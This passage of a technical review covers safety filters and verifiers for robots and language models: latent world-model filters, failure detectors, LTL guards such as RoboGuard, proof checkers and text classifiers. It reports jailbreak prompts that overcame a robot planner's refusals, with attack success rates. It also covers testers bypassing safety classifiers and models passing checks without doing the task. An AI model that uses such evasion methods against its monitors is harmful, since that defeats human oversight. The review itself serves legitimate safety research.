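with γ slightly below 1. The discount makes distant failures count for less. If the score stays at 1 until an unavoidable failure k steps away, where it drops to −1 for good, the solution is V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, V is positive for k of 69 or more. The filter would treat this certain failure as avoidable until it is 68 steps away, even though no action can prevent it by then. So even a perfect solution of the training equation gives an invariant set only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

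*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a variant called model-predictive shielding, which plans ahead during operation instead of using the learned value function and fallback policy. It still relies on the same encoder, dynamics and classifier.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets users state the rule with an image. A robot sweeps clutter from a table, and the user supplies an image of clutter in a region that must stay clear. The filter encodes the image and counts any latent state that resembles it closely enough as a failure. Training treats every recorded image as a possible rule, so a new rule requires no retraining. For any rule, this filter performed about as well as one trained for that rule alone. Agrawal and colleagues set the similarity threshold by conformal prediction, to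 limit how many labelled failures it misses. But the filter applies the threshold to V, and the limit doesn't cover errors in V.

### Imagined recoveries

A learned world model can predict a safe outcome for an action that leads to failure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* with a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The training recordings contained no drives into one of these regions. When the model had to predict such a drive, the imagined car jumped from that region to a safe place.

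The value function makes these errors worse because it takes the maximum over actions, which favours actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. Suppose failure is unavoidable, the fallback policy compares 100 actions, and the model independently has a 1% chance of misclassifying each one as safe. The chance that it misclassifies at least one is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Best-of-N selection has the same weakness, but here the search takes place inside the filter.

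UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues propose, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several small networks, each with different random starting values, learn to predict the next latent state. Their disagreement u is a measure of how little the training data say about a transition. The filter replaces the classifier score with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive scaling factor. The new score is negative if the state looks like a failure or if the disagreement exceeds ε. The fallback policy therefore learns to avoid both.

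The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. In one test, the researchers trained the world model on 1,000 safe drives only, so every failure was unfamiliar. The filter detected 95% of the unsafe states with their calibrated threshold, but 43% with a threshold 0.3 higher. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from familiar transitions, so it limits how often the filter classifies familiar transitions as unfamiliar. It doesn't limit the dangerous error of classifying unfamiliar transitions as familiar.

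In a harder simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The world model was trained on 3,000 safe and unsafe runs, and each filter was then tested from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Completed safely | Failed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
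| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The cruder measure doesn't distinguish a lack of training data from randomness in the task, so the filter also avoids situations that are merely unpredictable. UNISafe halved the failures under a rule that would be hard to express as a distance. But the arm still toppled the stack in one run in five, and the filter overrode the task policy about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the plain latent filter.

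Seo and colleagues also built a filter for a physical robot arm that plays Jenga, using 720 recorded runs, 90 of them failures. They replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the plain filter.

### Ensembles that agree on the wrong answer

Disagreement between networks is a useful warning only if they make different mistakes. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone that made a simulated car travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's networks had all learned from the same recordings, so they made the same wrong prediction. Their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts its threshold by comparing the value function's estimates with its later ones. The car crashed with this filter too, because both estimates came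 from the same faulty model.

After each step, Cao and Bansal's filter encodes the new image and measures how far the result is from the latent state the model had predicted. It then draws a ball around the model's next prediction, with a radius that depends on recent errors, and searches the ball for the latent state with the lowest V. If, for example, the predicted state has V = 0.4 but some state in the ball has V = −0.1, the fallback policy takes over. In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once, the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

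A theorem limits how often the true latent state falls outside the ball, but the limit is loose. With the settings for a simulated arm, the share of such steps should be at most 0.3 + 17/T in at least 95% of runs of T steps. For a run of 100 steps, that is 47%. With the settings for the physical robot, the limit is 62% and is guaranteed for only 75% of runs. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and interventions by the filter can violate this assumption. Cao and Bansal state that their method has no formal safety guarantee.

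A physical robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and a tomato that landed anywhere else counted as a failure. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful runs in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total. Under ordinary conditions, all four filters prevented a good number of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the plain latent filter and ACoFi prevented few, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the camera images arrived ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

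Because the replayed actions did not change in response to events, these runs test whether a filter steps in early enough, not whether a policy can finish the task afterwards. The results were less one-sided in a simulation with a live policy, where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase and the researchers introduced delays and timing errors. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, while the new filter allowed more failures and completed more tasks. The new filter becomes more cautious only after a prediction error, so it gives little protection if the first event it fails to predict is the accident itself.

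### Information that the encoder drops

The filters described so far assume that the latent state contains whatever the rule depends on. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy show in experiments that latent filters can produce unsafe behaviour when this assumption fails. For example, a hot pan and a cold one look the same in ordinary camera images, so no classifier that uses only those images can reliably enforce a rule about burns. According to Wan and colleagues, the study found errors in both estimating the current state and predicting the next one, and proposes more cautious filters in response.

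An encoder can also discard information that is clearly visible in the image. World models learn to predict their own next latent state, and an encoder can do well at this while leaving out an object that matters only for safety. Two scenes, one safe and one unsafe, may then have almost the same latent state. A filter has to treat them alike, so if it refuses an action in the unsafe scene, it also refuses that action in the safe one.

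Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and compute the overlap, which is the share of safe examples in cells that also contain an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of these safe examples to block every unsafe one, so the overlap is the minimum share of safe examples it refuses. For example, if one cell has 10 safe examples and another has 30 safe examples and one unsafe one, the overlap is 30/40, so the filter refuses at least 75% of the safe examples.

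Their test was a simulated maze in which a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block sits at a random place and is visible only in the camera images. The filter checks five pushes at a time and brakes the ball if it rejects them. The researchers compared three filter designs using the same 3,000 runs of random pushes. The first puts a classifier on the latent state of an ordinary world model, the second adds the safety labels to the world model's training, and the third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. They calibrated each filter to accept 2% of hazardous actions.

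| Measurement | Ordinary world model | World model trained with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards caused by the block and accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Matched pairs of scenes told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 4% | 1% | 7% |

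The two scenes in each matched pair differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model failed to distinguish the two scenes in any of the 600 pairs, although the block was clearly visible.

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as expected from the calibration. But the first accepted 15% of the hazards that came from the block. It still met its limit because most hazards came from the walls, which never move.

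Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, and 48% of runs ended in a collision. The filter with the separate encoder kept the same success rate and prevented most of the collisions. The other two filters allowed even fewer collisions, but mainly because they stopped the ball in more than 60% of the runs with a reachable goal.

The trained classifiers refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests, because they can make different decisions within a cell. Engineers can therefore use the overlap to compare encoders, but not to predict how many safe actions a finished filter will refuse. Mootz and colleagues tested one maze and one world model, and they calibrated the filters on random pushes rather than on the planner's pushes. The differences are large enough to make a separate encoder worth trying elsewhere.

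### Failure detectors

A latent safety filter checks an action before the robot carries it out. Other learned verifiers monitor a run and raise an alarm when it seems to be going wrong. SAFE (2025) trains a small network that reads the internal activations of a vision-language-action model and produces a risk score at each time step. SAFE calibrates the alarm threshold on successful runs.

The calibration cases determine which error a conformal threshold limits. Calibration on unsafe cases, as in the maze experiment, limits false accepts. SAFE's threshold comes from successful runs, so it limits false alarms but not how many failures the detector misses. The detector also depends entirely on the model it monitors. Wan and colleagues warn that such scores measure how familiar a behaviour is to the policy, and a familiar-looking failure may go undetected.

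Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (*SAFECAST*, 2026) tested SAFE under changed conditions, such as clutter, new objects and reworded instructions. They also built an improved version, SAFECAST, by adding runs with similar changes to the training and calibration data. The table gives F1 scores for three vision-language-action models. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, and a perfect detector scores 1.

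| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, physical robot | π0-FAST, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings. But for π0 on the physical robot, both scored lower than a rule that always predicts failure. That rule is useless in practice, but it scores well here because failures were common. If a share q of runs fail, its F1 is 2q/(1 + q), so a score of 0.73 means that about 58% of the runs failed. The detectors' scores are averages over nine threshold settings, whereas an engineer would choose one that suits the task. Even so, the scores give little reason to rely on either detector in new surroundings.

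The calibration sets were also small. For π0 on the physical robot, the researchers had 14 successful runs under the original conditions. A conformal threshold calibrated on 14 runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/15, or about 7%. Rajaprakash and colleagues say their extra data make the calibration more realistic but don't restore the formal guarantee when conditions change.

### Comparing predictions with results

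In *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the policy outputs actions in chunks of 50 steps, or five seconds, and receives no new images until the chunk ends. If an object slips from the gripper after the first second, the robot may continue for four more seconds as if it were still holding the object. Checking the policy's confidence at the start of the chunk can't detect the slip, because it hasn't happened yet.

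CheckVLA uses a separately trained world model to predict how the camera images should change as the robot carries out a chunk of actions. A second network turns the differences between the predicted and observed images into a risk score. If the score crosses a threshold, the policy rewrites the rest of the chunk. A new chunk takes about 0.3 seconds to compute, and the robot continues with the old actions in the meantime, so a late alarm may not help.

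Liu and colleagues disturbed simulated kitchen tasks and set each detector to target false alarms in 5% of successful runs. CheckVLA raised the alarm early enough in 77.9% of the disturbed runs, compared with 68.6% for the best detector based on the policy's own activations. The rate fell to 48.6% when CheckVLA's world model wasn't given the robot's actions, and to 37.9% when it was trained with shuffled actions. These comparisons show that the check depends on the actions, because without them a detector can't distinguish the expected effects of a movement from an accident.

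The better alarms had a smaller effect on task completion. The robot completed 47.6% of the disturbed tasks with CheckVLA and 43.7% with the best policy-based detector. Some failures came too late to repair, and sometimes the policy produced no good alternative.

In 25% of undisturbed runs, the policy was confident but the world model signalled high risk. These runs accounted for 48% of all failures. Another 25% of failures came in runs where neither the policy's uncertainty nor the world model's risk signal was high. A monitor that relied only on the policy's uncertainty would have missed both groups, or about 74% of all failures.

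Across the whole benchmark, CheckVLA had a task success rate of 36.1%, compared with 27.6% for a robot that replanned at fixed intervals and called the policy about equally often. The timing of the alarms accounted for 3.9 points of this 8.5-point gain, and the rest came from better rewriting and a memory of earlier steps. All the tests were in simulation. The conformal guarantee limits only unnecessary first alarms in successful runs, and the detector missed more than a fifth of the disturbances.

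### Scoring candidate actions

Vision-language models encode a good deal about everyday objects, so they may be able to judge robot actions without training for the task. Ali, Patlin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EVE* without changing the robot policy. When the policy's successive plans become inconsistent, the system draws five candidate paths on the camera image and prompts a vision-language model to choose one. A second verifier marks the target object in the image and prompts the model to suggest a recovery movement from a fixed list. The system averages the two answers and uses guidance to steer the policy's next actions towards the result.

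On four simulated tasks with one type of arm, average success rose from 72.2% to 76.2% (from 416 to 439 successes in 576 runs). This difference could easily be due to chance if the two sets of runs were independent. Two verifiers that other researchers had trained on robot data did worse in the same comparison. RoboMonkey, trained on 20 million synthetic examples, reached 71.2%. V-GPS, trained on 175,000 demonstrations, reached 9.9%, far below the 72.2% achieved without a verifier.

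These figures measure task success, not safety, and EVE can only steer the policy, never reject an action.

### Wrong programs, familiar and natural

Software offers a cleaner test of learned verifiers because researchers can collect many wrong outputs from different sources. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a language model repairs bugs and writes tests to check the repairs. Without further training, the model often writes tests that accept wrong repairs, since it may have misunderstood the bug in the same way when writing both. The researchers created wrong versions of repairs, for example by changing a boundary value or a logical condition, and rewarded the model for writing tests that rejected them.

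The training reduced the share of wrong repairs that the verifier accepted from 30% to 12.6%, and raised the share of correct repairs that it accepted from 68% to 80%, on a fixed collection of repairs. The benchmark's own tests determined which repairs counted as correct.

The results then depended on where the errors came from. The verifier rejected 91% of wrong repairs made with the same kinds of changes as in training and 84% of those made with other kinds of changes. It rejected 79% of wrong repairs from a language model that had supplied no training examples, and 74% of natural mistakes, which other models had made while trying to fix the bug.

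The false-accept rate therefore rose from 9% to 26%. The verifier accepted 78% of correct alternative repairs. By the earlier odds formula, a pass should lower the odds that a repair is wrong by a factor of about nine if the errors are familiar, but only by a factor of three if they are natural. An engineer who measured the verifier on artificial errors would overestimate its benefit threefold. Robot failure detectors raise the same concern, because researchers often train and test them on disturbances they created themselves.

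Mohsin and colleagues also reduced false rejects by penalising individual checks for failing on correct repairs. The share of correct alternatives that passed rose from 78% to 84%, and the verifier became slightly better at rejecting errors from other models.

### Cheap verdicts and credible verdicts

*No Free Checker*, a survey by Wan and colleagues, compares four families of verifiers by availability and credibility. A verifier is more available if it produces verdicts early, frequently and with few resources. It is more credible if a high score is stronger evidence that the robot did the task properly. The survey finds that credibility falls as availability rises across the four families.

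People judge a task most directly, but they are slow and expensive. Written rules take almost no computation to check in a simulator that reports every object's position, but on a real robot those positions have to be estimated first. Learned verifiers work directly from images and can score every moment of a run, but their accuracy depends on how well they generalise. Scores from the policy itself take the least computation and are the least direct. The CheckVLA results fit this ordering, since the separate world model detected more failures than any score from inside the policy but made runs take 18% longer.

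Language models can also write the rules. Code-as-Monitor, one of the systems in the survey, uses a multimodal model to turn a task into a program that checks geometric constraints during the run. The system confirms that each program runs, but not that it checks what the task requires, so the risk is now that the program specifies the wrong constraints, rather than that a model misjudges whether they are met.

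The accuracy a verifier needs depends on its use. When engineers use it to select training data or rank finished policies, its errors partly average out, and good average accuracy may be enough. Wan and colleagues ask for more than good average accuracy when the verifier supplies a training reward or decides whether an action may go ahead. There, something may be searching for inputs that the verifier misjudges, and a single region of wrong scores can make it useless. The survey notes that the clearest demonstration of a model learning to pass a check without doing the task comes from language models, not from robots.

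A policy that stopped training before the verifier existed can't have learned to exploit it. The verifier's average accuracy on that policy's outputs is a reasonable guide to its accuracy in use, if conditions stay the same and rejections don't lead the robot into unfamiliar states. It stops being a reasonable guide once the system uses the verifier to search for outputs, whether by resampling after each rejection, picking the highest-scoring output or training the policy further with the verifier in the loop. Search is harder to avoid in a latent safety filter, because the filter's fallback policy learns by maximising the filter's own estimate of safety.

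Researchers currently measure a verifier's errors in three ways, according to the survey. They compare its verdicts with human labels, train a policy on its scores and see how well the policy performs, or test how the verifier behaves when a policy exploits its mistakes. Agreement with human labels on a fixed set of runs is weak evidence of how often the verifier errs under search. Benchmark papers report a policy's pass rate on a check much more often than the check's own error rate. Wan and colleagues propose nine metrics that would let others test a claim about a verifier. They also want studies to report false accepts and false rejects separately for verifiers that select training data, because a false accept there trains the policy to fail. Separate reporting is even more important for a hard constraint, because a detector for rare accidents could be 99% accurate and still miss every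 accident.

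## Experiments with checkers around language models

Language models can write plans, control programs and proofs in formal notation, which an ordinary program can check against exact rules. A correct checker never accepts output that breaks the rule as written, whereas a network that judges camera images always accepts some violations. The main remaining risk is that the written rule differs from what people wanted.

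### The generate-and-verify loop

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed a design in which a language model generates a plan and external programs, called critics, check it. In a scheduling task, for example, one critic might check that nobody has two meetings at once. If a critic finds an error, the system adds the critic's feedback to the prompt and the model tries again.

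A system that checks a language model's plans is sound if every plan it accepts is valid, and complete if it finds a valid plan whenever one exists. According to *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), soundness comes from the critics that check the plans, and completeness depends on the model. A poor model therefore makes the system less useful, but as long as there is a fallback, it doesn't make the system less safe, however many attempts the model needs.

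*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) compared two ways of scheduling meetings. The reasoning model o1-mini solved 94% of the tasks on its own, for $2.70 across the whole test set. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, solved 97% for $2.48 when it had up to 50 attempts with a verifier. Both models are long outdated, but the difference in how they failed still matters. A sound verifier accepts no wrong schedules, so GPT-4o-mini's failures are the 3% of tasks left without an accepted schedule, while nothing distinguishes o1-mini's wrong schedules from its correct ones.

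*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) reports that models checking their own plans produce both false accepts and false rejects. Today's models are far more capable, so the finding is weak evidence of how often they err. But a model that misunderstands a task while planning may misunderstand it again while checking, just as the untrained code-repair model wrote tests that accepted its own wrong repairs. The paper also warns about people who keep prompting a model until its answer is right. In that case the person is the verifier, and the method fails when the person doesn't know the answer.

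### From a sentence to a formula

Safety rules for robots are usually first written as sentences, which must be translated into formulas before a checker can use them. Many systems use linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of states. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains LTL's two main operators with traffic lights. "Always P" means P is true now and in every future state, so a junction might have the rule "always (at most one light is green)". "Eventually P" means P is true now or in at least one future state.

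*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) enforces safety rules on household robots directed by a language model. It translates each rule into linear temporal logic (LTL), joins the formulas with "and", and converts the result into an automaton, a simple machine whose state records what has happened so far. For example, we can write the rule "don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf" as "(not at the bedside table) until (at the bookshelf)". The automaton starts in a waiting state. It moves to a violation state if the robot visits the bedside table first, or to a state where this rule no longer restricts anything if the robot visits the bookshelf first. The monitor removes actions that lead to a violation.

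In the paper's example, the robot has to deliver a book, and a sample plan in the prompt starts by fetching it from the bedside table. The monitor would block that step, so the robot has to go to the bookshelf before picking up the book.

A translator can easily get such rules slightly wrong. The standard LTL "until" also requires the robot to reach the bookshelf at some point, so a robot that stays in the kitchen all day obeys the sentence but violates the formula. LTL has a weaker "until" without this requirement, so the translator has to choose between the two.

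Another of the paper's rules requires the robot to visit the television after going to the lamp. The correct formula is "always (if at the lamp, then eventually at the television)". Without "always", the formula applies only to the first moment of the run, so a robot that starts anywhere except at the lamp satisfies it, whatever it does later. The mistranslated formula is still grammatical, and the monitor would enforce it as written.

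Even a correct "eventually" rule is difficult to enforce during a run. No single action violates the television rule, because the robot can always go to the television later, so the checker needs a complete plan or a deadline before it can reject anything.

### RoboGuard

A designer who writes a fixed list of formulas has to anticipate every place and object that matters. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built RoboGuard, a guard that writes its formulas during operation. The designer supplies general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a list of the robot's commands. As the robot explores, it builds a map of regions and objects. A language model applies the rules to this map and writes specific formulas, such as "never go to region 4" if a person is standing there. This model never receives the user's request, so a user can't word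 a request to make it drop a rule.

A conventional program then translates the robot's plan into the same notation and runs it through the automaton. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out; otherwise, the program substitutes behaviour that satisfies the safety formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output satisfies these formulas whatever the planner proposes. They note that safety therefore depends on whether the formulas match what the designer meant.

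The researchers tested a planner that used GPT-4o. They chose seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or entering a forbidden area, and worded each request in ten ways. With three simulated environments, this gave 210 trials per type of prompt. Because the planner usually refused direct requests, they also used prompts designed to overcome its refusals. The table shows how often the harmful requests succeeded.

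| Type of prompt | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard adversarial template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Adversarial prompt tailored to the planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial prompt tailored to the guard, with full access to its internal state | not applicable | 5.2% |

The guard blocked none of the ten safe tasks, but ten is too few to show that false rejects are rare.

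Because the program enforces its formulas correctly, the researchers trace the remaining failures to missing or wrong formulas. Some trials required the language model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool, and others involved complicated rules about the order of events. In a separate test in the office building, 4.3% of attacks succeeded. The figure rose to 12.8% when the model wrote formulas without first reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when its sampling was also made more random. The formal part of the guard was the same each time, so the sixfold difference came entirely from the formulas the model wrote.

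GPT-4o also wrote the formulas, so the guard and the planner were only partly separate. Hiding the user's request protects the guard from manipulation but not from gaps in GPT-4o's knowledge.

On a physical wheeled robot, the tailored prompts succeeded in all 35 trials without the guard and in none with it. If the trials were independent, this would put the success rate with the guard below about 8% with 95% confidence. In one demonstration, the map contained no people at first, so the guard had no rule about them. When the robot detected a person, the guard generated a formula that stopped the robot from approaching them. The researchers note that the guard needs an accurate map and that LTL may be unsuitable where the robot's dynamics matter, as with braking distances. A robot with RoboGuard would still need a filter that works with distances and speeds.

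### Code for industrial controllers

Factories run conveyor belts, valves and pumps with programmable logic controllers (PLCs). A PLC repeats a short cycle, called a scan, in which it reads the sensors, runs its program and sets the outputs. A generated program may compile and still start a pump one scan too late.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) tested programs from eight language models on 301 PLC tasks by running them scan by scan. Averaged over four generation methods, the share of programs that behaved correctly was 11.92 percentage points lower than the share that compiled. The paper's own method generates several candidates, repairs them using the compiler's error messages, and selects among them using tests it also generates. This raised the pass rate from 74.63% to 83.31%, eliminating about a third of the failures, but about one program in six still failed. Generating more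 than five candidates took more computation without improving the result.

These tests supply a fixed series of inputs, whereas in a real plant the controller's outputs affect its later inputs. If the program opens a valve, the tank fills and the level sensor's reading changes. *PLCWorld* (2026) therefore connects each generated program to a simulated plant. This can reveal errors that a fixed series of inputs would miss, but it covers only the situations simulated.

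Formal checkers can cover every input sequence within the limits of their model. According to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), the most mature open-source tool is PLCverif, which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has used in production since 2019. PLCverif translates controller code for established verification programs. Because it analyses the code itself, it works the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the code. It also gives engineers ready-made patterns for stating requirements, so they don't have to write temporal logic themselves, which removes one source of translation errors.

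In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) instead automate this step by using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn plain-language requirements into properties for a formal verifier. This is more flexible than a fixed set of patterns, but the specification then depends on how the model interprets the requirement.

### Proofs that a computer can check

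A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing such proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. The part that must be trusted is small and stays the same however unreliable the model is.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The company's model Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Because a computer has checked the proof, a mathematician can trust it without reading it all, and only needs to confirm that the one-line final statement and the definitions it uses express Fermat's claim.

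Program specifications are usually long. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported a project with the company Theorem that avoided part of this difficulty by starting from fuzz tests that the maintainers of many open-source libraries had already written. Fuzz tests feed random inputs into a program and check for crashes. The project turned each test's expected outcome into a formal property, and Claude had to prove that the property held for every input.

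EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, in a few weeks, Claude proved that 239 test programs from 123 libraries exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover the compiled machine code and were checked by the proof assistant Rocq. When Claude could not find a proof, the result was a specification without a proof rather than a false assurance.

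The proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). During the work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't cover faulty hardware, programs with several threads, or parts of a library that the test program never calls. In the same month, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about the complete run of a Linux program on x86, a much more common type of processor. Proofs about machine code don't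 rely on a correct compiler, but *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that they still rely on the models of the processor and operating system, which need their own validation.

An attempt to break a verified program shows how much these assumptions matter. Ten AI agents had written a compression library, lean-zip, and proved theorems about it in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another agent then ran the library about 106 million times on test inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program depends on. It also found a way to crash the library's archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything.

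One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original data. A program that copied its input without compressing it would also satisfy this theorem, and only the library's other theorems, which are about the compression format, rule out such a program.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem states what people wanted. For example, the no-crash proofs wouldn't rule out a payment program that subtracts money from the wrong account without crashing or failing an assertion. Such errors are called logic bugs, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

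The specification can also be missing altogether. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 short programming problems ten times each in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. They used the prompt from an earlier study. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs contained any postcondition, which is a statement of what the output must satisfy. For the rest, the checker had established little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. (This last test is strict, because a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference.)

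A postcondition can also be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Vempaty and colleagues built a system in which every program must have a proof that refers to its specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs in one benchmark and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may have other causes, such as an error in the conversion to another programming language. The stricter requirements also left few finished programs, with only 535 of 6,870 attempts in the second benchmark succeeding from start to finish.

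An assumption that is too narrow has a similar effect. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a model had to specify a program that takes a number k, which may be as large as the number of distinct elements in a list. The model required k to be smaller than that number, so any proof based on its specification would leave out the case where the two are equal. A similar mistake in a robot's specification could exclude the heaviest load it is allowed to carry.

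In the worst case, the assumptions contradict each other and make everything provable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to formalise the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became a vacuously true theorem.

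Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, also cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics. In another, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. So a second language model helps to check a translation, but it reintroduces the errors of a learned verifier.

Engineers can test a specification before relying on it. They can run a postcondition on outputs known to be right or wrong, which would expose the specification that accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7. They can also look for a case that satisfies all the assumptions, which would expose the false step about 3ˣ. In the project with Theorem, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal definition of the language. OpenNET reports that this interpreter and the standard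 one gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and that the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. Such a comparison can reveal errors in the definition, which the proof assumes is correct.

### Classifiers for text

A chatbot should not give detailed help with chemical or biological weapons, but there is no usable formula for determining from the words of a reply whether it is dangerous. For rules like this, developers train classifiers, which are learned verifiers for text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for the user's prompts and another for the model's replies. Both learn from examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

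*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced this pair with an "exchange classifier" that judges each reply together with the prompt. The paper then added a first stage that uses little compute to screen every exchange and forwards only suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations. The second stage combines such a probe with a separately trained classifier. The probe adds almost no compute because it uses activations the chatbot already computes, but this also means it is not separate from the generator.

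The researchers measured protection by paying testers to look for serious gaps. A gap counted as serious if testers could use a single approach to get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious gaps found | Test queries | Gaps per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
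| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version, without probes | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

These figures are not miss rates, since testers send many queries while developing one approach. The counts are also so small that finding two gaps in 226,000 queries could be luck, since about four would be expected at the old rate. The final version had the lowest rate, and in more than 1,700 hours no tester found an approach that obtained fully detailed answers to all eight questions.

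False rejects are easier to measure. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. The 0.05% is an upper limit on its false rejects, since some of the flagged exchanges were presumably harmful. The 2025 system added 23% to the cost of running the chatbot. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more than the researchers' version of the 2025 system, and the final system cost less than a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. If the 23% also applies to the researchers' version, the final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the chatbot.

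A classifier with these figures uses little enough compute to run on every conversation, but it doesn't enforce a hard constraint. Expert testers have bypassed earlier versions of these classifiers. Theoretical work indicates that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter with much less computing power than the model it guards cannot catch every harmful exchange.

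## Deployed safety filters and accident investigations

Safety filters were in daily use long before anyone attached one to a generative model. The best-documented ones protect aircraft and road vehicles, and most of them constrain a human pilot or conventional software.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. The pilot corresponds to the generator. Pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns, become disoriented in cloud, or concentrate on a target and forget their height. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 fatalities occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and the system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right,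 it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 fatalities.

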